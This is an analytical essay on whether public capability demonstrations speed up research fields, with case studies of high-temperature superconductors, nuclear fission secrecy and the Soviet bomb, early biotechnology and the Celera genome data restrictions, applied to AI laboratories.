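# Do public capability demonstrations speed up the whole AI field?

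## What a capability demonstration is and how it could change a field's pace

A capability demonstration is a public showing that some technical feat is possible, whether or not anyone explains how to do it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the feat might be a program beating a Go champion, a chatbot holding a conversation, or a model finding a mathematical proof. Money, researchers and papers often follow, but it is much less clear whether the demonstration is the reason, and whether the field then advances faster than it would have anyway. The answer matters to laboratories deciding whether to show a result. Keeping it quiet gives a laboratory more time if showing it would speed up every competitor, but otherwise secrecy has little benefit and some drawbacks.

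Such a surge happened in physics. In September 1986 two IBM researchers in Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, reported that a copper oxide became superconducting (lost all electrical resistance) at 35 kelvin, or about minus 238 degrees Celsius, which was remarkably warm for a superconductor. In early December a University of Tokyo group announced in Boston that it had confirmed the finding. Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, recalls a "frenetic period of a year or so" after that, which peaked at a physics meeting in March 1987. Pendlebury, in *On the Crest of a Superconductivity Tsunami*, reports several hundred superconductivity publications in the early months of 1987. There was a similar jump in a database of crystal structures, where this family of copper oxides had no new entries in the ten years before the discovery and 22.3 a year in the ten years after, according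 to *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026).

### What a laboratory can reveal

In a capability demonstration, a laboratory reveals only that a system works. In method disclosure, it also publishes how it got the result, in enough detail to help others repeat it. In a release, it makes the system itself available as a product, through a programming interface, or as downloadable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

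Capability demonstrations and method disclosures usually come together, so their effects are hard to separate. Bednorz and Müller's paper was both, because naming the compound more or less revealed how to make it, and the powder was easy to make. A mathematical proof by an AI is closer to a pure demonstration. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't contain instructions for training a model that finds proofs. A rival laboratory that reads it learns that such a model is within reach, but still has to work out how to build one.

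A rival that knows the method can skip much of the search, and one with access to the system can also use it as a tool, probe it, or train its own model on the outputs (distillation). A laboratory that asks whether to "publish" is therefore asking several questions, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others.

### How a demonstration could speed a field up

One way a demonstration could speed up a field is by reducing doubt about feasibility, even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a firm gives an idea a 10% chance of working, and success would pay five times the cost of trying. The expected return is half the cost, so the firm doesn't try. Then someone else makes the idea work. The firm may still doubt its own ability to copy the result, but if it now puts its chances at 50%, the expected return is two and a half times the cost, so it tries.

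Beliefs can change a lot this way. One week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The best measurements of how firms react to rivals' results come from drug development, where trials have dates and clear outcomes. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines how companies respond to rivals' Phase 2 trials, the mid-stage tests of whether a drug works in patients. When successes among drugs with a similar mechanism of action rose by one standard deviation, the probability that a firm started its own Phase 2 trial rose by 1.65 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation rise in failures lowered it by 1.17 points. The effect held for drugs that work in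 the same way but not across the wider class of treatments, which suggests that a success draws firms to a specific approach and doesn't just make them more optimistic in general.

Within the same therapeutic class, where drugs compete for the same patients, the effects reversed. Rivals' successes lowered the probability of a new trial by 1.08 points, and rivals' failures raised it by 1.86. A rival's success is evidence that something can be done, but also that the rival may already have taken the market. Which of these matters more to an AI laboratory probably depends on whether it expects the market to have room for several sellers.

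Firms also follow signals that carry no information. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023) describes a study of 9,041 projects at the 15 largest drug companies. A rival's early moves made a firm more likely to take a project into trials, but projects chosen this way did no better. The follower's odds of approval improved only when the rival had successfully completed Phase 2 for the same condition. This link is only a correlation, and perhaps some diseases are easier for every firm to develop drugs for. The AI counterpart would be the difference between a laboratory announcing a huge training run and showing a result.

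Investors also respond to demonstrations. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that start-ups first funded in a hot market were more likely to go bankrupt, but that those that went public had higher valuations, more patents and more citations to those patents. Their results suggest that plentiful capital is partly the cause, because it makes experiments cheap enough for investors to back more unusual ideas. A funding boom after a demonstration could therefore widen the range of ideas that get tried as well as waste money.

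Researchers also move into AI. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used 7.2 million computer-science papers to classify researchers each year under AI, systems or theory, and counted 918,862 changes of subfield. AI was the destination in 53.81% of them. With only three subfields, that is a modest lean toward AI, but its effect accumulated, and AI's share of the field's papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

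Demonstrations can also change a field's pace through fear. In a race, each developer's effort and caution depend on how close it thinks its rivals are, and a demonstration gives it new information about that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest in which each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, which pushes all of them to go faster than they would jointly choose. The model doesn't include demonstrations, so it can't be used to estimate how much a given one adds to the pressure. Governments react as well, sometimes just by providing money. After the superconductor discoveries, the US Congress funded a programme to develop power applications.

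AI laboratories earn revenue mainly by releasing models, since customers can't buy a demonstration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better models earn more money, which buys computing power to make still better models. For now, though, investors fund most of the laboratories' spending because they expect future returns, and current sales cover much less. So a striking result can change budgets even with no product attached, as long as investors believe it will lead to future revenue.

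### What works against the speed-up

Some of the extra effort is wasted on duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If two laboratories run the same experiment in the same month, the field learns only as much as it would from one. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to research resources and found an average exponent of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the resources raises the output of ideas by only about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

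A related worry is that crowding reduces the variety of research. Lu and colleagues measured how unevenly computer scientists spread their attention over topics, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The figure stayed near 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared. New ideas increased sharply after that breakthrough, as they had after an earlier one in 2012, and then declined. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a field using up the raw material for its next breakthrough, which goes further than their data. The study counts nouns in the text of papers as ideas, and fewer new nouns could also mean that researchers have found something that works and are continuing with it. Lu and colleagues concede that concentration can be efficient. Their study measures variety, and nobody knows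 how much losing variety slows progress.

Chips and skilled staff are scarce, at least for a year or two after a surge begins. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates whether AI laboratories can make up for a shortage of computing power with more research labor. In the baseline model, they easily can. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most capable systems, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips. The data don't settle which version is right. In another model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of AI "time horizons", the length of task that systems can complete, by 45 to 50%. If chips matter that much and factories can't make more of them this year, new money mostly raises the price of existing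 chips.

Openness can also slow a field in a less obvious way, because a laboratory that expects a rival to publish soon may hold off spending its own money until then. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration tightened its rules on reporting trial results. The drug study by Cunningham and colleagues found that the median length of a Phase 2 trial then rose from roughly 700 days to roughly 900, and the share of Phase 1 trials with a follow-up trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Something else that changed around 2017 could explain these shifts. Stronger evidence is that firms became less likely to start a trial when related trials had finished but not yet reported, and that this pattern appeared only after the rule took effect. Greater openness gave firms a reason to let others go first. AI laboratories have the same incentive to wait, though a large reward for being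 first is a strong incentive not to.

Finally, some of a surge's gains may come from overhang, which is progress that was easy to make but that nobody had yet made. Money that arrives early lets the field make this progress sooner but leaves less of it for later, so slower progress afterwards may cancel part of the gain.

### Why a surge proves little by itself

Whether a demonstration caused a surge depends on what would have happened if the demonstration had come later or not at all. Nobody can observe that, so the usual substitute is the period before the demonstration. It is a poor substitute because demonstrations tend to come when activity in a field is already rising.

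The Riemann proof shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one demonstration. A month earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had proved a weaker relative of the hypothesis. If funding for mathematical AI now rises sharply, the cause might be the November proof, the October one, or the steady improvement in the models that led to both. Without the November proof, another might have appeared soon after. It is also hard to tell how much particular results drew researchers into AI. In the data of Lu and colleagues, which start in 1990, AI gained more authors than it lost in every year, so researchers were already moving into the field before the famous results of 2012 and 2017.

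The copper oxides, by contrast, had no earlier trend that could explain their growth, with zero entries a year before the demonstration and 22.3 after. Without it, some other group would have found the family later, perhaps in 1988 or 1995. The demonstration's effect is the length of that delay, which can't be estimated from the database. A natural experiment can sometimes provide an estimate, if an event exposed some people to the news and not others, almost by chance. Researchers have also estimated what firms' participation in AI conferences would have been without the 2012 breakthrough, but participation, too, is only an input.

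The inputs to research, such as money, people, computing power and attention, can grow quickly while progress keeps its old pace. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a finding that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Someone who counted only the researchers would have seen an enormous increase, even though the rate of doubling stayed the same. Hernandez and Brown suspect something similar in AI, where investment rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018. They think this increase was probably important for *maintaining* the rate of algorithmic improvement.

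Superconductors show both patterns in turn. The record temperature at ordinary pressure jumped from 35 kelvin to about 90 in early 1987 and to 125 in early 1988, which was a real acceleration. It then rose only to 134 in 1993 and was still there in 2007. New papers and database entries kept appearing long after the record had mostly stopped rising.

### From extra inputs to time saved

Suppose a demonstration really does bring in inputs that wouldn't otherwise have come. How much sooner does the field get anywhere? A standard starting point is the equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take from the economist Charles Jones:

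growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, I is the inputs, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The most important parameter here is λ, which determines how much more inputs at a given moment would speed up the field. If λ were 1, doubling the inputs would double the speed, but duplicated work makes λ less than 1.

This example assumes λ = 0.5, which makes speed proportional to the square root of inputs, so a field needs four times the inputs to go twice as fast. It also assumes that a demonstration raises inputs by 3% for three years and, for simplicity, that they would otherwise stay flat.

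- The speed rises by a factor of 1.03^0.5 = 1.0149, or about 1.5%.
- In three years the field covers ground that would otherwise have taken 3 × 1.0149 = 3.0447 years.
- It ends up 0.0447 years ahead, which is 16 days.

With inputs 30% higher, the factor is 1.3^0.5 = 1.1402. After three years, the field is 3 × 0.1402 = 0.42 years ahead, or about five months. To gain a whole year in that time, inputs would have to be 78% higher throughout. The exponent β does not affect these results, because the field would have met the same harder ideas at the same level of progress without the extra inputs, only later.

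The 0.5 is an illustration. Gan uses the same value, also as an assumption. The answer moves a lot with it:

| Exponent λ | Inputs 3% higher for three years | Inputs 30% higher for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 days | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 16 days | 5 months |
| 0.85 | 28 days | 9 months |
| 1 | 33 days | 11 months |

The 0.2 is the average from Sequeira and Neves. The 0.85 is the top of the range in a table of older studies in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), where the lowest estimate is 0.10. Most of these numbers come from patents and national economies, and nobody knows how well they apply to a handful of AI laboratories. Erdil and colleagues are pessimistic about such estimates because, in practice, the data often can't even rule out an exponent of zero. They also warn that doubling spending does not double input, since large budgets push up prices and the last researcher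 hired may be less productive than average. A 30% rise in spending therefore means a smaller rise in input, which corresponds to a point to the left of the table's 30% column.

Inputs to AI research also grow over time. Cunningham and colleagues, in their work on self-improvement, put the growth of research effort at roughly threefold a year. At that rate, being 30% above trend means being less than three months ahead of schedule. This growth also shrinks the time saved, because a field without the head start catches up quickly when each year's effort is much larger than the last. With λ = 0.5, the 16 days become about 8 and the five months become a little over two.

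These figures cover only the channels that work through inputs. When followers learn from a demonstration which approaches to drop, each researcher and each chip becomes more productive. In the equation, this raises θ and leaves I unchanged. If it made a field 10% faster for three years, with ordinary inputs flat, it would save 3.6 months whatever the value of λ, and the gain would not appear in spending data.

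## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1949

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium into lighter elements, a process physicists soon called fission. The news reached the United States in January 1939 and sent physicists to their laboratories, as *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) recounts. The Princeton physicist Louis Turner (1940) reviewed the subject a year later. His article has 133 references, nearly a hundred of them to papers published after the discovery, according to *Turner's Bibliographic Review of Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (The Science Bookstore, 2013).

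### The neutron measurements

Fission would matter outside physics only if a splitting nucleus released neutrons, which could then split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that such reactions might lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Szilard didn't yet ask for anything definite, but he promised to cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing.

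Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia University had just found the same thing. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and three days later agreed to delay them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results in manuscript. Leading British physicists supported the plan, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

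Joliot refused, cabling that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had reported in February on neutrons from fission. Szilard replied that the report concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot still wanted to publish. Their letters show that Joliot accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory that might work on the question. According to Weart, the French also feared that someone else would publish first, and that they would then struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. They assumed that laboratories everywhere were attempting the same measurement, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

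On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about this time, though Weart says only that the French work may have prompted them.

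Weart concludes that the publication set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany. The dates are consistent with this, but they don't show which publication was responsible. Joos wrote in April, after his Göttingen colleague Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on uranium, and Hanle could have relied on the French paper from March. If both French papers had stayed secret, German and Soviet physicists would have had to make the measurement themselves, which took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source. The delay might have been months. But they already had the idea, and so did newspaper readers, because the headline of the February news report had mentioned a possible explosive chain reaction.

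Official interest was also slow to produce research. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on setting up a chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940. In July 1940, 15 months after the French estimate, three Soviet academicians appealed to their government for urgent work on uranium (quoted in Shamberg 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain in the spring of 1940, were the first to understand clearly how a bomb could work, and they kept it secret.

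### The graphite result

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions hadn't come up yet, and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense". They did so the following year. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design in February 1940. In May he persuaded Turner to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. The paper predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

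In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which passed the harmless ones and held back the rest. Authors would still get credit as of their papers' original dates. The *Physical Review* published the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

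The most disputed of the withheld results concerned graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon nuclei capture neutrons. The result, 3.0 millibarns, was low enough for a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to.

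In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured graphite's neutron absorption at 7.5 millibarns. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe judged graphite unsuitable, and the Germans relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, also blamed Bothe's measurement afterwards.

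Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that the Germans were right to give up on graphite. They corrected the wartime measurements with modern data:

| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite, Siemens | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American commercial graphite (AGS/AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
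| American reactor-grade graphite, 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | – |

Boron absorbs neutrons strongly, and the best German graphite contained a lot of it. Siemens had made its graphite from American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and later had to use dirtier coal-based coke, which the steel industry also needed. The Americans solved the problem only after physicists learned, in the winter of 1941–42, of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the truth mostly by luck, since he had used impure graphite and a flawed method, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

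The Germans also worked out much of this themselves. Hanle reported in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's high reading. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but rejected graphite because it saw no practical way to make purer carbon.

This argument is strong for 1942 but weaker for 1940. Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3.0 for carbon, so a published American measurement of 3.0 would have given Bothe good reason to suspect his sample. German physicists might then have started looking for cleaner graphite a year earlier, while the project still had the army's support. They would still have needed better coke, or a way of removing boron that nobody invented until 1947. So even if keeping the measurement secret prevented that search, it probably didn't prevent a German reactor.

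Even with a reactor, Germany would still have been far from a bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive project by about mid-1940. They think it never began a bomb programme. They dispute the work of the historian Mark Walker, who thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with what they had. But both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort. Popp and colleagues cite a wartime nuclear budget of about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

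The graphite case was close to ideal for withholding a result, because one number helped decide between two routes, the follower had measured it wrongly, and checking it was hard. Yet historians can't say that secrecy changed the outcome. Secrecy also had a drawback, because the British didn't have the number either and, like the French, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov read in the journals

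Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium in 1940, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that the two countries were working on a weapon. Colleagues and officials ignored his letters, so in 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

Flerov could draw this conclusion because fission research had produced about a hundred papers in its first year and was unlikely to run out of results in its third. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but Shamberg writes that by late 1941 Flerov could find nothing new. He could tell from this that others were working on fission, but not whether they were succeeding.

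His letter probably didn't matter much. Shamberg says it wasn't decisive, and according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, it might not have made a difference by itself. Soviet agents had already obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and in March 1942 the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, prepared a summary of the British work for Stalin.

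Another reader of the journals, Leonid Kvasnikov, may have had more influence. He ran scientific and technical espionage for the secret police, and when he noticed the same gap, he told his officers abroad to find out where the uranium research was going on. The physicists' attempt to hide their work had given a spy agency a reason to look for it, though it isn't clear how much of the later intelligence came from Kvasnikov's request.

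### The bomb as a demonstration

The Soviet Union set up an atomic project in February 1943 but kept it small. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In April 1945 the uranium mines had 565 workers, and donkeys carried ore down mountain paths. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of pure uranium for his first experimental reactor and had almost none.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree creating a committee under Beria with power over every ministry whose help it needed. In September the committee approved adding 20 more institutions to the research. Whole factories came under its control, and prisoners built its plants. Kurchatov's reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

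Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the bomb*, stresses that the Soviet crash programme came only after Hiroshima had shown that the bomb could be built. But some of the growth had started earlier. Stalin's government gave uranium mining to the secret police in December 1944 and set up a large mining enterprise in May 1945. Also in May, a Soviet team went to defeated Germany, where it found about 100 tons of uranium compounds that became fuel for Kurchatov's reactor. The biggest early shortage therefore eased for reasons unrelated to Hiroshima. The end of the war would also have freed people and money.

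Stalin's agents had told him about the American test in July, before the bombing of Hiroshima. He had dismissed earlier intelligence about bomb projects as disinformation, but he couldn't do that once a city had been destroyed. Holloway thinks Stalin's immediate fear was that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. The bombing therefore made a Soviet bomb more urgent as well as proving that such a weapon worked, and we can't measure the two effects separately from this case.

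The Soviets could also read about the method. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the American project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It disclosed part of the method, and outsiders could build on it. Physics Today (2012) describes how William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began with the report that autumn and used their own knowledge of physics to go well beyond it. The report helped Soviet scientists choose among possible approaches. But Kurchatov had already favoured plutonium in March 1943, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, so the report was probably more useful to countries without a spy at Los Alamos.

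Espionage gave Kurchatov a bomb design that used explosives to compress the plutonium. His team still had to check everything, since nobody could be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb was misleading, and Soviet physicists succeeded with their own designs in 1953 and 1955. They might well have built their first atomic bomb without him too, though later.

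Even with all this help, the Soviets took about as long as the Americans to get from a first reactor to a first test. The Americans took 31 and a half months from the start of Fermi's reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the Soviets took 32. The Soviets did it in a ruined country with much less industry, so the demonstration, the report and the spies may have made up for their poverty. Their project sped up more clearly when the crash programme began. It had almost no uranium then, but it had a working reactor 16 months later.

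American planners had expected the Soviet bomb to take about a decade. They knew that Stalin was aware of Hiroshima, so their error shows how far they underestimated Soviet physicists, factories and spies, not how much time the Soviets gained from the bombing.

Companies and governments have different reasons to follow a demonstration. Stalin didn't need to expect a profit, and an American bomb made a Soviet one more valuable to him, whereas a drug company often holds back when a rival succeeds in its own market. Secrecy was also easier in fission research than it is in AI. A few journals published most of the results, and physicists who would have opposed censorship six months earlier accepted it by June 1940 because of the German advance through France. The physicists also had nothing to sell, whereas AI laboratories that withhold results still offer products that rivals can study.

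The biggest difference from AI may be how quickly a follower can use what it learns. The Soviets first had to mine uranium, purify graphite and build reactors. An AI company that already owns the right equipment could act on a rival's result much sooner.

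## Genetic engineering and the human genome

Unlike the fission physicists, who hid their results, the biologists who invented genetic engineering published theirs, though they stopped doing some of the experiments for a few months. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, published a method for splicing pieces of DNA together and copying them inside bacteria. Some biologists feared that someone would put dangerous genes, such as those from a cancer virus, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions.

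### The rush into biotechnology

Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, according to *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, and molecular geneticists and investors set up Biogen two years later. Established drug companies paid university laboratories to do similar work. In 1978 Genentech and City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria. Genentech went public in October 1980 and raised about $35 million. Its share price rose from $35 to as high as $88 on the first day, although the company had no drug on the market.

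According to Brozek's *Early Investors Remain Bullish On Biotech*, there were 20 biotechnology companies with no reported revenue in 1980. About a decade later there were 1,000, with revenue of $2 billion a year.

This growth is hard to credit to any one event. Genentech's first investors put in their money two years before the insulin result, so the 1973 method was enough to persuade them. Later investors also knew that bacteria could make a human drug and, after October 1980, that people would buy shares in a company that didn't yet sell one. Also in 1980, the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms, and the Bayh-Dole Act let universities patent federally funded research. The founders of a company in 1981 could have been responding to any of these events.

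If Genentech had not made insulin in bacteria, another group probably would have soon afterwards. Groups at Harvard and in San Francisco were working on it, and the Harvard group got bacteria to make rat insulin in 1978. Genentech may therefore have brought the demonstration forward by only a year or two.

### Why companies started near scientists

Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied where American biotechnology companies started. In a Newswise release about their paper, Brewer said that "the firms grew where the scientists were located". She contrasted this with the view in economic theory that anyone with the right financing and knowledge can freely use an innovation.

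Gene splicing took skills that people learned at the laboratory bench, often from someone who already had them. Anyone could read the 1973 paper or hear about the insulin, but a company also had to hire people with those skills or work with them. That was easier for companies located near them, so companies did not appear wherever investors had money. Boyer kept his university post after founding Genentech.

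This is good evidence that news of a result isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that the news had no effect. News of the insulin reached every American city at about the same time, so it could explain why a company started in 1979 rather than 1985, though not why it started in San Francisco rather than Houston. Cities with leading scientists also tend to have large universities and many other skilled workers, which could attract companies on their own. For AI, the finding suggests that a demonstration mostly helps followers who already employ people able to act on it.

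### Whether new drugs came sooner

Genetic engineering produced drugs that were otherwise hard or impossible to get. American regulators approved the bacterial insulin in 1982, though diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle. The benefit was clearer with human growth hormone, which doctors used to get from the pituitary glands of corpses. They stopped in 1985, after learning that some patients had caught a fatal brain disease from it. Regulators approved Genentech's version, made in bacteria, that October.

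The technology clearly mattered, but it's less clear that the surge of money after 1978 brought drugs to market much sooner. Human trials take years however much a company spends. Across the drug industry, the number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling through the 1980s and 1990s. That decline has many causes and might have been worse without biotechnology, but it shows no sign of an acceleration.

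Publicly traded American biotechnology companies didn't make a profit as a group until about 2008, so the excitement of 1980 was a poor guide to when results would arrive. By Brozek's figures, average revenue per company was still only about $2 million a year around 1990. The money wasn't necessarily wasted, since patients and rival companies can gain from research that loses money for its investors.

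### An announcement that sped up the genome project

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers formed a company, Celera, to do it within three years. Williams (2010) recounts in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that the public project then moved its completion date to 2003 and promised an earlier draft. It had aimed for a near-perfect sequence, but now it wanted to get most of the genome into the public domain as soon as possible. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public project declared its work complete in April 2003.

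Many observers credit Celera with the speed-up. If they're right, the public project sped up in response to an announcement, because Celera hadn't yet sequenced anything. The announcement was credible because Venter had already led the sequencing of a bacterium's whole genome in 1995. It also threatened the public scientists' goal of keeping the genome free for everyone to use. But faster sequencing machines came onto the market at about the same time, and the project might have revised its plans anyway.

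### What happened to Celera's genes

The contest also created a natural experiment. Laboratories in the public project had to post their sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera's 2001 draft included 1,682 genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced, and the company controlled their use by contract until the public project sequenced them in 2002 or 2003.

Celera let anyone view its data, including these genes, on its website or get a free DVD, after agreeing not to sell or redistribute the data. Academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and any firm that wanted to turn a gene into a product had to negotiate a licence. The drug companies knew the same data would be free by 2003, but they paid because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

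Williams compared these genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. For each gene, she counted later scientific papers, links to diseases or other traits, and use in diagnostic tests.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Shortfall for Celera genes after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12–15% |
| Genes with a possible or confirmed link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 28–35% |
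| Genes with a confirmed link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

The unadjusted gaps are larger than the true effect because part of the public project targeted medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. The last column adjusts for the number of papers on each gene before 2001 and, at one end of each range, also for the gene's location in the genome. It gives the remaining gap as a share of the average for all human genes. Williams summarises the effect as a fall of 20 to 30%, though the adjusted fall in papers is smaller.

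Scientists might still have had reasons to neglect Celera's genes that their earlier papers don't reflect, so Williams also followed each gene over time. Research on a Celera gene increased in the first year after the restrictions ended and stayed higher. If scientists had only been holding finished papers until they were free of Celera's terms, it would have spiked and then fallen back.

Her cleanest test uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and how much scientists had studied a gene before didn't predict which year that happened. The genes freed in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as the others. But they still had fewer known links to traits through 2009, and the data are consistent with each extra year of restriction setting research back a full year. The temporary restriction seems to have caused a lasting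 delay, though there were too few genes to rule out a somewhat shorter or longer one.

Academics avoided Celera's data even though they could use it for free. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the terms let her share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had to tell Celera what they planned to make in order to negotiate a licence, and Celera was developing gene-based products itself and could have copied their ideas.

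These comparisons can't show whether research as a whole slowed down. A scientist put off by Celera's terms may have studied another gene instead, which would have shifted research between genes without reducing the total. Williams acknowledges this. If the second choice was a worse project, there would still be some harm, but less than 20 to 30%.

Celera's effect on the public project could also outweigh the harm from its terms. The terms restricted each affected gene for one or two years, which adds up to about 2,300 gene-years. Getting all 27,882 genes in Williams's data one month earlier would gain about as many. This comparison treats every gene as equally valuable, and it overstates the harm by assuming that research on the restricted genes stopped completely. If Celera's entry brought the whole genome forward by even a month, it probably did more to speed up research than its terms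 did to slow it down. Williams doesn't estimate the effect of Celera's entry, but she notes that getting the genome sooner could have been worthwhile despite the restrictions.

### Gene patents

Patents also restrict the use of a gene, and for much longer than two years, but Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research and commercial investment. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to this later work. A simple comparison with unpatented genes would mislead, because the genes that ended up with patents had looked more valuable beforehand. Sampat and Williams got similar results when they compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones and when they used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others.

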